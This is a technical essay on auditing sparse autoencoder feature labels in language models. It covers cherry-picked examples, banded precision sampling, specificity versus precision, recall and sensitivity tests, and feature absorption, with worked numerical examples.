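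The experiments used Adult, a standard dataset of census records, and DiCE, a tool that searches for counterfactuals partly at random. The simulated provider ran DiCE with ten seeds for each person and secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. In the first test, the auditor had full procedural access. When the provider claimed to return the explanation at the shortest distance, the auditor caught the false claim by rerunning the code on ten people. The same ten people showed no discrepancy when the provider claimed to return the explanation with the fewest changes, because many explanations tied. Among the first 100 people, eight showed a discrepancy. At that rate, by the sampling formula, ten random cases would miss the problem 43% of the time, and the auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of catching it.

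The team next tested whether standard quality scores could reveal the selection. They ran DiCE with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the search, each with and without the ban on sensitive attributes, for a total of 200 runs on the same 500 people. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the run with the ban needed fewer changes on average than the run without it. DiCE tries changing one attribute, then two, and so on, and stops at the first change that works, so chance strongly affects the result. Banning some attributes can also steer the search away from useless changes. Changing the search seed made more difference than changing the model seed, and changing DiCE's search method made even more. A run with the ban could therefore pass for an ordinary run with another seed.

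Hinns and colleagues conclude that cherry-picked explanations are "statistically indistinguishable from baseline explanations". This is a little too strong for the comparison of matched pairs. The ban brought no such advantage in the other 75 pairs, so someone who could compare many runs of both sorts would probably notice a difference. The conclusion does hold for an auditor who has only the one run that the provider reported, as is normally the case.

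### How far the result carries over to features

The study involved no neurons or SAEs, so these numbers don't apply to features, but part of the reasoning does. Rerunning a stated procedure can show that a published example is genuine, but not that it is typical, and a publisher who tried several SAEs or datasets can report only some of them. A reader who has only a feature's published examples is in much the same position as the auditor with explanation-only access.

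Someone who can run the SAE is in a better position than any of these auditors. An auditor can seldom list every counterfactual for a person, because a random search can keep returning new ones. But once the model and the SAE are fixed, a feature has exactly one activation on each token in its context, so its firings on a corpus form a finite list. A random sample from that list will reveal a common second meaning, however the published examples were chosen.

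The definition of cherry-picking also doesn't cover the most common problem with labels. If a publisher promises the 20 inputs with the highest activations and shows exactly those, none is cherry-picked, but the label can still be wrong for most of the inputs that activate the feature. Checking only whether the publisher followed the stated rule would not reveal this error.

The room for selection varies from case to case. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for models that beat a simple baseline on accuracy but no longer ranked the baseline's most important input among the top three. An hour's search found no such model on about a third of the 23 datasets, while on a similar share almost every more accurate model met both conditions. The paper suggests that an auditor build many plausible alternatives and see where the reported result falls among them.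 For SAEs, an auditor could compare the published feature with random features from the same dictionary. If it is much cleaner than nearly all of them, it doesn't represent the dictionary well, whatever the reason for choosing it.

### What people infer from examples

Outsiders also have to draw the right conclusion from the examples they see. The largest experiment on this is reported in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), which expanded an experiment by Borowski and colleagues to nine image networks and 767 randomly chosen units. Crowd workers saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, and used them to judge which of two new photographs activated it more. Of more than 130,000 responses, about 76,000 passed the quality checks. When the reference images were photographs and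 the two new ones came from the extremes of the unit's activations, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

For two of the networks, the team then made the task harder by taking the new photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very end. The reference images stayed the same. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile. With synthetic reference images, it fell almost to chance. Units that people had understood well in the easier version were not reliably easy to understand in the harder one. From the top examples, people had learned to recognise other extreme cases, but had learned much less about how the unit behaved the rest of the time.

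The harder task was arguably unfair if a unit's strongest and moderate activations reflect different behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that the activations form a single smooth hump without a separate peak at the top, but two meanings with overlapping activations could also produce that shape. If strong and moderate activations do reflect different behaviour, labels based on a unit's top examples are even less reliable, because they describe only part of what the unit does.

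In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied features from small language models. Two of the authors inspected 30 random features from each SAE, excluding those that fired less than once in 100,000 inputs. For each feature, they looked at the top 20 examples and a random selection of weaker firings. They set a fairly high bar for calling a feature interpretable, such as a clear pattern in all 20 top examples that continued through the weaker ones. In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, 80% of the features passed on average, ranging from 60% to 97% across layers.

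Thirty features is a small sample, so for a layer where 80% passed, the 95% confidence interval runs from 61% to 92%. That interval accounts for sampling error but not for the raters' mistakes. Kissane and colleagues expect mistakes in both directions, since raters may be overconfident and pass a feature that is really polysemantic, or may miss a pattern too abstract to spot. They give no error rate for either, and the raters were judging their own SAEs.

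More recent human studies have tested other things. In *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), three annotators each judged 50 language-model features by reading a feature's label and two similar texts, then picking the text on which the feature fired. With one method's labels, they were right on an average of 31.67 of the 50 features, compared with 25 expected from guessing. This shows that some labels help readers only a little, but not whether a missed second meaning was the reason. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) had people infer a concept from five top images and predict further activations, but covered only two hand-selected features of vision SAEs. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) tested how a label's format affects people's understanding, and used only features whose labels were already accurate.

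Selection can hide a second meaning in a language-model feature, but no published experiment appears to measure how often outsiders miss it. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. A team could find features whose random firings show two clear meanings, give one group of readers the top examples and another group a random sample, and ask both to list the meanings they see.

### Rules for publishing features

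Publishing a random sample of features lets readers see what a typical one looks like. Kissane and colleagues published pages for 30 random features per layer of GPT-2 Small. But a sample that gives every feature the same chance will usually miss the few that contribute most. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation across all features. Across the SAEs tested, the ten features that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation, and in some SAEs more than 30%. The most dominant features were also harder to interpret than the rest. A random sample of 30 from a dictionary of 24,576 has only about a 1% chance of including any of the top ten. A publisher could add a second sample that selects features with probability proportional to their average dominance.

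Readers can apply the formula for n if they have a random sample of firings for each feature shown. Researchers need to state how they drew the sample, since taking equal numbers of weak, medium and strong activations distorts the share of firings that fit each meaning. If 90% of firings are weak but only a third of the sample is, a meaning found only in weak firings will look rarer than it is. Readers can't use random firings to estimate recall or the feature's effect on the output.

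A random sample can still be cherry-picked unless the rule for drawing it was fixed beforehand, because a publisher who dislikes one sample can draw another. Three random firings of the rivers feature are rarely all about rivers, but a program that redraws until they are needs only 37 attempts on average, which takes almost no time. Labels can also change with the draw. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) drew ten passages at random from a feature's top 100, five times over. Each draw produced its own label and score, so a publisher could choose the most flattering of the five.

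The publisher can prevent this by announcing the corpus, the sample size and the random seed before looking at any activations. Hinns and colleagues recommend declaring seeds in advance, combining results over several seeds, and sharing standards within each field. A rule set in advance may still be a bad one, such as "show the 20 highest activations". The announcement also has to cover earlier decisions, because a publisher who fixes the seed but tries ten corpora still has ten samples to choose from. Sharma and colleagues think that registering an analysis plan in advance would help only if the plan covers all the models and settings that the researchers might search.

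If a publisher releases every feature in the dictionary, readers don't have to wonder which ones were left out. If the release includes the SAE's weights and the model is open, readers can also sample inputs on which a feature fires. Feature pages alone are less useful, because a dictionary has thousands of them and each may show only the examples that activate the feature most strongly.

Even a complete release covers only the SAE that the developer chose to publish. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same SAE design on the same data with different random seeds, often fewer than half of the features recur. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare or context-specific ones vary a lot. A striking rare feature may therefore appear in one training run but not another, and a developer who trained five SAEs could release the one that contains it.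 Barez and colleagues recommend reporting how stable features are across seeds, which requires the developer to train more than one SAE and report them all.

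## Checking whether the feature fires only where its label says

A label implies, first, that the feature fires only on inputs that fit the label. Precision is the share of firings that do fit, and it can be estimated by reading a sample of firings and counting those that fit. The sample has to include weak firings as well as strong ones. The method comes mainly from two Anthropic studies. Bricken and colleagues rated samples from the whole range of a feature's activations, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, had a language model grade individual firings.

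### The procedure

Someone who can run the model and the SAE can check a label in six steps:

1. Fix the corpus, the sample size and the random seed, then record every firing of the feature on that corpus.
2. Sort the firings into bands by activation and note how many each band holds.
3. Draw the same number of firings at random from each band, with the text around them.
4. Give some of these firings, without the label, to a person or a model who describes whatever pattern they see.
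5. Give the rest to a grader who knows the label, but not the activations, and who decides whether each firing fits.
6. Report the share that fits in each band, and combine the bands into an overall precision.

The fourth step matters because a grader who checks firings against the label "rivers" will record ten bank tokens as ten failures, while a reader who hasn't seen the label is more likely to notice that the tokens have something in common.

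To combine the bands, multiply each band's precision by its share of all firings and add the results:

precision = Σ (share of firings in band b) × (precision in band b)

Suppose the invented rivers feature has a maximum activation of 12, and we sort its 1,000 firings into four bands by strength. The weakest band holds 420 of the 500 bank tokens and all 200 tokens that fit no pattern.

| Activation | Firings | About rivers | Precision | Total activation |
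|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 | 60 | 60 | 100% | 630 |
| 6 to 9 | 100 | 90 | 90% | 745 |
| 3 to 6 | 160 | 90 | 56% | 706 |
| 0 to 3 | 680 | 60 | 9% | 919 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 3,000 |

A checker who grades 25 firings from each band and pools the 100 grades without weighting them will report a precision of about 64%, more than twice the true figure, because the 60 strongest firings count as much as the 680 weakest. Weighting each band by its share of all firings centres the estimate on the true 30%, with a 95% margin of about 8 percentage points either way. A plain random sample of 100 firings would have a margin of about 9 points, so sampling by band loses no accuracy here. It also guarantees 25 firings from the strongest band, whereas a plain sample would include about six of them.

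### Bands, tokens and graders

Bricken and colleagues used 11 bands of equal width between zero and the feature's highest activation. Equal widths cover strong firings in detail, even though there are few of them. The alternative is to put the same number of firings in each band, for example a tenth of the total. The overall precision is then the plain average of the bands' precisions, with no weighting needed, but the detail among strong firings is lost. With ten such bands, the rivers feature would have one band from somewhere above 6 up to 12, and six bands entirely below 3.

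Equal-width bands also have a weakness, because the single strongest firing sets their width. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* lists features of Llama 3.1 whose highest activation occurs only on the marker that opens every text. One of them, labelled 'occurrences of the word "this"', reaches 245 there, and activations on that marker can be orders of magnitude higher than on ordinary words. Eleven equal bands up to 245 would each be about 22 wide, so every ordinary firing might fall in the lowest band. It is best to drop the marker before setting the bands.

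Either choice is defensible if the checker reports the number of firings in each band. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of the 2024 study, recommends adding these counts to Anthropic's feature pages, which show samples from evenly spaced bands without stating what share of the firings each band represents.

The grader also needs to know whether to judge the token or the passage. A Llama 3.1 feature labelled as covering coffee's origins, effects and cultural significance fires on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". A grader who saw only the token would count the first case as a failure. Judging whole passages is too lenient, since a page that mentions a river once would support a "rivers" label even if the feature fired on an unrelated word. A reasonable compromise is to highlight the token, let the grader read the text around it,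 and count tokens rather than passages. In a language model that reads from left to right, text after the token cannot have caused the firing, so the grader should look for the reason in the text before it.

Human graders are slow. A model can grade thousands of firings, but its mistakes distort the weak bands most. Suppose a model accepts 95% of the firings that fit and wrongly accepts 5% of those that don't. In the weakest band of the rivers feature, where the true precision is 8.8%, it will report about 13%. If a is the share of fitting firings that it accepts and e the share of non-fitting ones, the correction is

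true precision = (reported precision − e) / (a − e)

A person can estimate a and e by grading a few hundred of the same firings.

### A feature that a program can grade

For their Arabic-script feature, Bricken and colleagues replaced the grader with a short program, which they call a proxy. It scores the string s that ends at a given token by how much likelier the string is in Arabic script than in the data as a whole:

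score = log [ P(s | Arabic) / P(s) ]

By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the brackets equals P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic). The program sets P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character in the string is in Unicode's Arabic blocks, and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. With P(Arabic) set to 0.0013, the share of Arabic script in the training tokens, the ratio's natural logarithm is about 6.6 for a purely Arabic string and −16.4 for any other, so the two are easy to separate. The program requires no judgement and can grade every firing, so sampling is unnecessary.

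The feature's overall precision was 81%, but precision varied widely with activation strength. Of the feature's weakest firings, 25% were on Arabic script, compared with 98% of those above an activation of 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the rate expected by chance, so the weakest firings still carried information about the script.

Some of the apparent failures are errors by the program, which counts punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts as non-Arabic. The same team's proxy for DNA sequences accepted only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G, so it rejected "TGG AGT" for its space. The team read a sample of cases where the DNA feature and its proxy disagreed, and found that the feature had correctly indicated DNA in all but two. Judged by the proxy alone, the feature's weak firings would have looked much less precise than they were. Whether the grader is a program, a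 person or a model, a checker should therefore read some of the rejected firings before counting them against the feature.

### Blind ratings across the range

Few concepts are as easy to recognise by program as Arabic script. For a broader view, the team also blindly rated 162 features and neurons, covering 412 activation bands in total. The rater formed one interpretation of each unit from its firings at all levels and the output tokens it promotes, then scored each band separately.

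The median score of 12 for features can't be converted into a percentage of firings that fit the interpretation, so it doesn't by itself show high precision. Only five of the scale's 14 points depend on how well the strongly activated tokens in the band fit the interpretation. The rest cover the rater's confidence, the fit of the promoted output tokens, and how narrow the interpretation is. A band could in theory get no points for its firings and still score 9, which is above the team's pass mark of 8. This is unlikely, because a rater would hardly be confident in an interpretation that the firings contradicted.

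It is also a median over evenly spaced bands, which gives the rare strong firings more weight than they have in the data. The person who scored the bands had based his interpretation on the same feature's firings, so the ratings don't test whether an existing label holds for new firings.

The team also left out part of the dictionary. Of its 4,096 features, 168 never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens, and 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. Leaving out the features that never fired is harmless, but the 292 rare ones make up 7% of the dictionary, and the team had the impression that almost none of them can be interpreted.

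Stronger bands fitted the interpretations better than weaker ones, which fits the team's suspicion that weak activations hide other meanings. One explanation they offer is that the SAE has learned a direction slightly off the right one. Suppose it is off by 20°. An input that contains the intended concept at strength 10 overlaps with the learned direction by 10 × cos 20°, or 9.4. An unrelated concept at strength 10, lying exactly along the error, overlaps by 10 × sin 20°, or 3.4. If the encoder's constant is −2, the activations are 7.4 and 1.4. A single misplaced direction can therefore make the feature look clean at strong activations and mixed at weak ones.

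### Grading firings from 0 to 3

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Its features often covered ideas that no list of characters can capture, so the team gave the grading to another model, Claude 3 Opus. It compared each firing with the label and chose one of four grades:

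- 0: the label has nothing to do with the text
- 1: the label relates to the wider text, but only vaguely or far from the marked tokens
- 2: the label relates loosely to the marked tokens, or to the text close to them
- 3: the label cleanly describes the marked tokens

Claude 3 Opus graded how well roughly 1,000 firings of each of four features fit their labels: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, monuments and popular tourist attractions, and transit infrastructure. The team checked a number of the grades by hand. The strongest firings all fit their labels well, and the grades fell as the firings weakened. For example, the bridge feature fired weakly on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts.

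Grading firings from 0 to 3 separates near misses from unrelated inputs, which a yes-or-no grade can't do. But calculating precision from these grades requires deciding which ones count as a fit. If 100 firings receive 40 threes, 30 twos, 20 ones and 10 zeros, the precision is 40% when only threes count and 70% when twos count as well. Someone who sets the cutoff after seeing the grades can pick the one that gives the higher precision.

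The team chose the four features because their meanings were straightforward, and says they aren't representative of the dictionary. Using the same scale, it also found that random SAE features were significantly more specific than random neurons. This supports using SAEs over neurons, but a feature can be much more specific than a neuron and still fire mostly on inputs that don't fit its label.

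### Labels that fail on Llama 3.1

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, by Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, repeats parts of Anthropic's work using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The public SAEs it uses have about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and the labels come from o4-mini, an OpenAI model.

Some labels held up in their sample texts, including one for expressions of regret, mourning and sadness and one for lists. The label "mentions of coffee and related terms", on a feature in layer 18, also held up. The authors tested it with sentences written for each of the four grades, from quantum physics at 0 to a cappuccino in a coffeehouse at 3, and found that the activation rose with the grade. This test starts from chosen sentences and measures how the feature responds, the reverse of Anthropic's check, so it can reveal only the failures that someone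 thought to write a sentence about.

Another feature, in layer 29, is labelled "references to coffee" but fires on the token "coff", so it fires on "coffin" as well as "coffee". Lowering its value also made the model avoid the word "coffin". Similarly, a feature labelled as being about Morocco fires on "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals".

A banded sample could easily miss the coffin problem. If the corpus mentions coffee 19 times for every mention of a coffin, the label has a precision of 95%, and a reader needs to check 59 random firings for a 95% chance of seeing at least one coffin. On a corpus of funeral notices, the same label would be wrong almost every time. Precision therefore depends on the corpus as well as the feature and the label. When a shared spelling might explain the firings, typing in a few words with that spelling is a faster test than sampling.

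A feature in layer 18 labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" fires on the word "exposure" whatever the context. In one sample text, it fired on exposure to loud noise, exposure to new ideas, and a photographer getting "the perfect exposure" for a sunset. A reader who didn't know the label would probably have said the feature fires on the word "exposure", which is simpler and covers all three cases.

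The authors also compared five features from layer 18 whose labels all mention coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". For each label they chose ten words or phrases that should suit it best, then rescaled the activations so that they could compare the features. If the labels distinguished the features, each set of words should have activated its own feature most. That happened for two of the five sets. The authors conclude that the labels can't tell these features apart, which is a little too strong for the feature about cafés. It responded to its own words with a score of 4.18, and the next feature scored 2.50. The test is also hard on a feature labelled as concerning drinks, particularly wine and coffee, because that feature fires mainly after phrases such as "cup of" or "drank" and stays silent on "coffee" alone.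 (It fires on "cup of poison", too.)

The plainest failure needs no grading. A feature in layer 15 has the label "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" and fires on 96.67% of tokens. The number of firings that fit a label can't exceed the number of tokens in the corpus that fit it, so

precision ≤ (share of tokens that fit the label) / (share of tokens on which the feature fires)

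If as many as 1% of tokens concerned climate change, this feature's precision could be at most 1.03%. For the rivers feature, the limit is 0.04% / 0.1%, or 40%, and the true precision is 30%. Neuronpedia prints each feature's density, so an outsider needs only a rough guess at how common the concept is to calculate this limit.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt say that they lacked the resources to be "exhaustive or even properly representative" and offer their examples as a caution against generalising from good ones. Their examples show that such failures occur in a widely used set of public SAEs. They don't show how common the failures are, which would require grading a random sample of features, each across its bands. The examples also come from a much smaller model and much smaller dictionaries than the ones Templeton and colleagues studied.

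### Two meanings of "specificity"

Bricken et al. and Templeton et al. both use "specificity" to mean precision. In statistics, specificity is TN / (TN + FP), where the true negatives (TN) are the non-matching inputs on which the feature did not fire.

The rivers feature has a statistical specificity of 998,900 / 999,600, or 99.93%, although 70% of its firings don't fit the label. A feature that fired on a random 0.1% of tokens would score 99.90%. Almost any feature that rarely fires will score above 99%, whatever its label, because it is silent on nearly all the tokens that don't fit the label.

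The two quantities are connected. If b is the share of tokens that fit the label, r the recall and s the statistical specificity, then

precision = rb / [rb + (1 − s)(1 − b)]

With b = 0.0004, r = 0.75 and s = 0.9993, precision is 30%. Raising it to 90% at the same recall would require cutting the false positives from 700 to 33. That would raise s only from 99.93% to 99.997%, and both values round to 100%.

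In medicine, a test's specificity is often informative because doctors commonly use the test where the disease is not so rare. A concept in a language model's training text may occur only once in thousands of tokens, and at that rarity a high statistical specificity is little evidence that a feature fires only where its label says. Papers on features also use the word in several ways. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* uses it for activations that rise as sentences come closer to the label. The rating scale of Bricken and colleagues awards points for a "specific" interpretation, meaning a narrow one. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which studies a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, charts "specificity and sensitivity" side by side, the usual pair in medical statistics. Readers therefore need the definition, or the counts behind the figure,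 before taking a specificity above 99% as support for a label.

### Do weak firings matter?

Precision usually falls in the weak activation bands, so whether a label passes can depend on whether those bands are counted. Templeton and colleagues are not too concerned about them because they expect very weak activations to mean little. They report that setting small activations to zero can improve specificity at the low end without substantially increasing the SAE's reconstruction error. They also say that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. Bricken and colleagues similarly note that most of the Arabic feature's total activation comes from Arabic text, even though its weakest activations occur on mixed text.

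*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that a name based on a feature's strongest activations can misdescribe its ordinary ones, like calling water "the drowning liquid". It points out that Anthropic chose the names from top examples, displayed those examples most prominently, and tested the bridge feature's influence at ten times its highest activation. All of this evidence comes from activations at or above the top of the range.

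The evidence from reconstruction error is weaker than it looks because weak firings contribute little to squared error. Each feature's direction has length 1, so removing a firing of size a adds roughly a² to the squared error if the rest of the error is unrelated to that direction. Removing a hundred firings of size 1 therefore adds about as much error as removing one firing of size 10, although the hundred firings contain ten times as much activation in total. An SAE could lose many weak but meaningful firings with little increase in its reconstruction error. The argument from influence is also limited, since Bricken and colleagues can defend it firmly only for one-layer models.

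Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons why the grades might fall. The activation may reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present. Or the feature may respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ones, as the bridge feature seems to do with other landmarks. In either case, the weak firings would be a real part of what the feature does, and a somewhat broader label would describe them correctly. The SAE may also separate concepts imperfectly, or overlapping directions may interfere with each other. The weak firings would then be closer to noise.

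Reading examples from the weak bands without seeing the label helps to decide between these explanations. In a random sample of 25 firings from the rivers feature's weakest band, about 15 would be about financial banks. It would be a mistake to call this second meaning noise, because the band holds 68% of the feature's firings and 31% of its total activation. If the 25 firings were instead about lakes, canals and harbours, the label would just be too narrow. If no reader could find anything in common among them, they would most likely be noise, although the pattern might be too abstract to spot.

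The intended use also matters. A monitor that raises an alarm at any value above zero is affected more by weak firings than by strong ones, because weak firings are far more common. The climate-change feature would set it off on nearly every token, even if the feature's strongest firings were about the climate. Ignoring the rivers feature's activations below 3 would raise its precision to 75% and lower its recall to 60%. The label on the feature page should then include the cut-off, as in "rivers, above 3".

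## Checking whether the feature fires everywhere its label says

A label such as "rivers" also implies that the feature fires on every input about rivers. Examples of firing can't disprove this, because they don't include the inputs that the feature missed. Someone could read all 1,000 firings of the invented rivers feature, find the 300 that are about rivers, and still not know whether the feature missed 100 other river tokens in the corpus or 100,000.

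The feature is silent on 999,000 tokens, and only 100 of those are about rivers, so someone reading a random sample of them would find about one miss per 10,000 tokens. Measuring recall therefore requires searching for inputs that fit the label.

### Finding inputs that fit

The checker collects or writes new inputs that fit the label, asks someone to confirm that they fit, runs them through the model and the SAE, and counts how many make the feature fire. Out of 100 new river tokens, the rivers feature would fire on about 75, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 8.5 percentage points. The person who confirms the inputs should not know which ones made the feature fire, because they might otherwise dismiss a miss by deciding that the sentence was about a canal rather than a river.

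Inputs from natural text show how the feature behaves in ordinary use, but they are hard to find. River tokens are 1 in 2,500, so collecting 100 at random means reading about 250,000 tokens. Searching for the word "river" is quicker, but it skips "the Danube" and "upstream", which may be the tokens the feature misses. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* mentions two better searches from earlier work. One uses the label to filter a corpus for relevant passages, and the other builds short word patterns with wildcards from the feature's own examples and looks for matches.

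A language model can write new inputs in seconds, even for a very rare concept. But these inputs will tend to be typical examples of the concept, so the feature's recall is probably higher on generated text than on natural text.

The result also depends on the threshold for firing and on where in the text the feature fires. If a feature fires on 1% of tokens at random, it will fire somewhere in 72% of 128-token passages, whatever they are about. The checker should therefore mark the token that should activate the feature and check whether the feature fires there.

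The new inputs can also be too similar to the old ones or too different. Changing one word of a known example tests little more than that example. If the label is "rivers", a paragraph on irrigation law tests how broadly someone reads that word. Reporting recall separately for similar and distant inputs is safest.

### Testing a feature without its label

When a feature doesn't fire on an input that fits its label, the label may be wrong or the feature may be unreliable. For example, a feature might fire reliably on European rivers but have the label "rivers". If a model writes texts from the label, some will be about the Amazon or the Mississippi, and the feature won't fire on those. If the model instead imitates examples that the feature fires on, its texts will be about European rivers, and the feature will fire on them. A feature that fires erratically on rivers will do badly on both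 sets.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* uses only the second kind of text, so a bad label can't lower the score. The team argues that this matters more for SAE features than for neurons. A neuron is part of the model, so when it doesn't match its description, the description is wrong. An SAE feature is a learned approximation of something in the model and can itself be faulty.

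For each feature, the team searched 2 million tokens of text and collected 15 examples, each with ten tokens of context on either side. Ten were the examples where the feature fired most strongly, and the other five were drawn at random, with stronger firings more likely to be chosen. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts with the same properties as the examples. The feature's sensitivity score was the share of these new texts that made it fire. In early trials, the team also showed GPT-4.1-mini an automatically generated label for the feature, but the new texts then made the feature fire less often, apparently because some labels were too general or imprecise.

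The main test used an SAE with about 1 million features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. The team drew 10,000 features at random and kept 2,061. It dropped features with fewer than 15 examples, and features that fired on less than 90% of their examples after it shortened them to a few words. Without the second rule, a feature that needs a long context would look unreliable because the test texts are short. But the results cover only about a fifth of the features drawn, and they leave out features that rarely fire.

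Most of the 2,061 features scored well, though scores ranged from 0 to 1. Even among the 1,347 features whose labels let a language model predict their firing with a score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts and 23 on no more than a fifth. With only ten texts per feature, some low scores would occur by chance, but not this many. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 86%, only about ten would score 50% or lower.

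Eight of the well-labelled features scored zero. For three of these, the team suspects the problem was in the new texts, because they began with the token that should have activated the feature and so gave it no context. About 30% of the generated texts had five or fewer tokens before that token, and these texts more often failed to activate the feature.

To check whether the misses were genuine, annotators compared individual texts with a feature's examples without knowing where each text came from. Of 62 generated texts that had failed to make their feature fire, they rated 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples and only one "unrelated". Of 24 texts on which the feature had fired, they rated 83% indistinguishable. They rated all 16 texts written for some other feature weakly related or unrelated. This is good evidence that the generated texts looked right to people. But the texts may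 have lacked a pattern that neither the model nor the annotators identified, in which case the feature should not have fired.

The team also checked whether the generated texts copied the examples. A generated text shared a run of five or more tokens with an example 3.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for two examples of the same feature. Generated texts shared such runs with one another slightly more often, at 4.3%.

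Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. Across 29 Gemma Scope SAEs, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with 1 million, so the larger dictionaries missed about twice as many texts. The trend persisted when the team adjusted for how often features fire, and also appeared in a separate collection of smaller SAEs covering seven SAE types and two models. At a given size, SAEs that let more features fire per token had higher sensitivity.

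A feature with more than one meaning can still get a high sensitivity score. For the rivers feature, the top ten examples would probably all be about rivers, and so would about three of the other five. GPT-4.1-mini would write mostly about rivers, and the score would be near 75% and barely reflect the 500 bank tokens.

### How a specific feature silences a general one

For most concepts, nobody can list all the inputs that fit. Spelling is an exception, since a program can check a word's first letter. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses spelling to study absorption, in which a general feature does not fire on an input that fits its label because a more specific feature fires instead.

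"A Is for Absorption" gave Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. The paper then trained one linear probe per letter on the activations at that last word. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. For each letter, the paper picked the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's and compared the two on F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). No SAE matched the probes' F1. The letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs where few features fired per token, and low precision and high recall in SAEs where many fired.

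In one SAE on layer 3, feature 6510 seems to mean "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Another feature, 1085, fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT".

Feature 1085's decoder direction overlaps with the S-probe about a fifth as much as feature 6510's does. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on other words, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S". When the team set feature 1085 to zero, the model became much less confident that "short" starts with S, and no other feature had nearly as large an effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the S-direction from feature 1085 and repeated the test, so the feature was supplying the first letter as well as the word.

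### Why training rewards this

Let s and t be perpendicular unit vectors, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and t is the direction for the word "short". An ordinary word that starts with S has activations x = s, and "short" has x = s + t. Ideally, there would be one feature for each direction. Both features would then have a value of 1 on "short", adding 2 to the sparsity penalty.

In the absorbing solution, the general feature measures the overlap with s − t instead of s. On an ordinary S-word its value is still 1, but on "short" it is

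(s − t) · (s + t) = 1 − 1 = 0

The specific feature's decoder direction is s + t, so it reconstructs "short" by itself with a value of 1. Both solutions reconstruct every word perfectly, but the absorbing one reduces the penalty on "short" from 2 to 1.

Chanin and colleagues also prove this for partial absorption. Let δ run from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), let p be the share of inputs that are "short", and let q be the share that are other S-words. The average penalty from the two features is

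p(2 − δ) + q

which falls as δ rises, so training favours more absorption. The proof allows the specific feature's decoder direction to grow longer than 1. If its length has to stay at 1, as in standard training, the feature needs a value of √2, about 1.41, to rebuild "short", which is still cheaper than 2.

The proof assumes that "short" always comes with "starts with S" and that both always have the same strength. In experiments with four artificial concepts, Chanin and colleagues relaxed both assumptions and usually found partial absorption. In one case the general feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00, and it didn't fire at all when its concept was a little weaker than usual. A checker who counts any value above zero would record the 0.22 as a success. Absorption also appeared in an SAE that limits how many features may fire instead of penalizing their values, because absorption leaves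 room for another feature to fire.

### Measured rates and remedies

Chanin and colleagues define the absorption rate as

absorption rate = (words with absorption) / (words that the probe classifies correctly)

A word counts as absorbed only if none of the main features for its letter fire and one other feature, pointing at least slightly in the probe's direction, affects the answer far more than any other. The rate therefore leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features absorb the letter together. It also covers only layers 0 to 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because after that the model has already moved the first-letter information to a later token. Even so, the team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser SAEs.

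*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs, widened the measure to include partial and shared absorption. Absorption got worse with size in all seven types of SAE it compared, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE.

The Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, comes from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Training asks for several reconstructions at once, each from only the first m features, and adds up the errors:

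L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

In their largest experiment, m took the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, and a separate rule limited how many features fired. Suppose the "starts with S" feature is among the first 2,048 and the "short" feature is not. If the "starts with S" feature doesn't fire on the word "short", the reconstruction from the first 2,048 features lacks the S-direction and its error goes up, so training no longer favors absorption.

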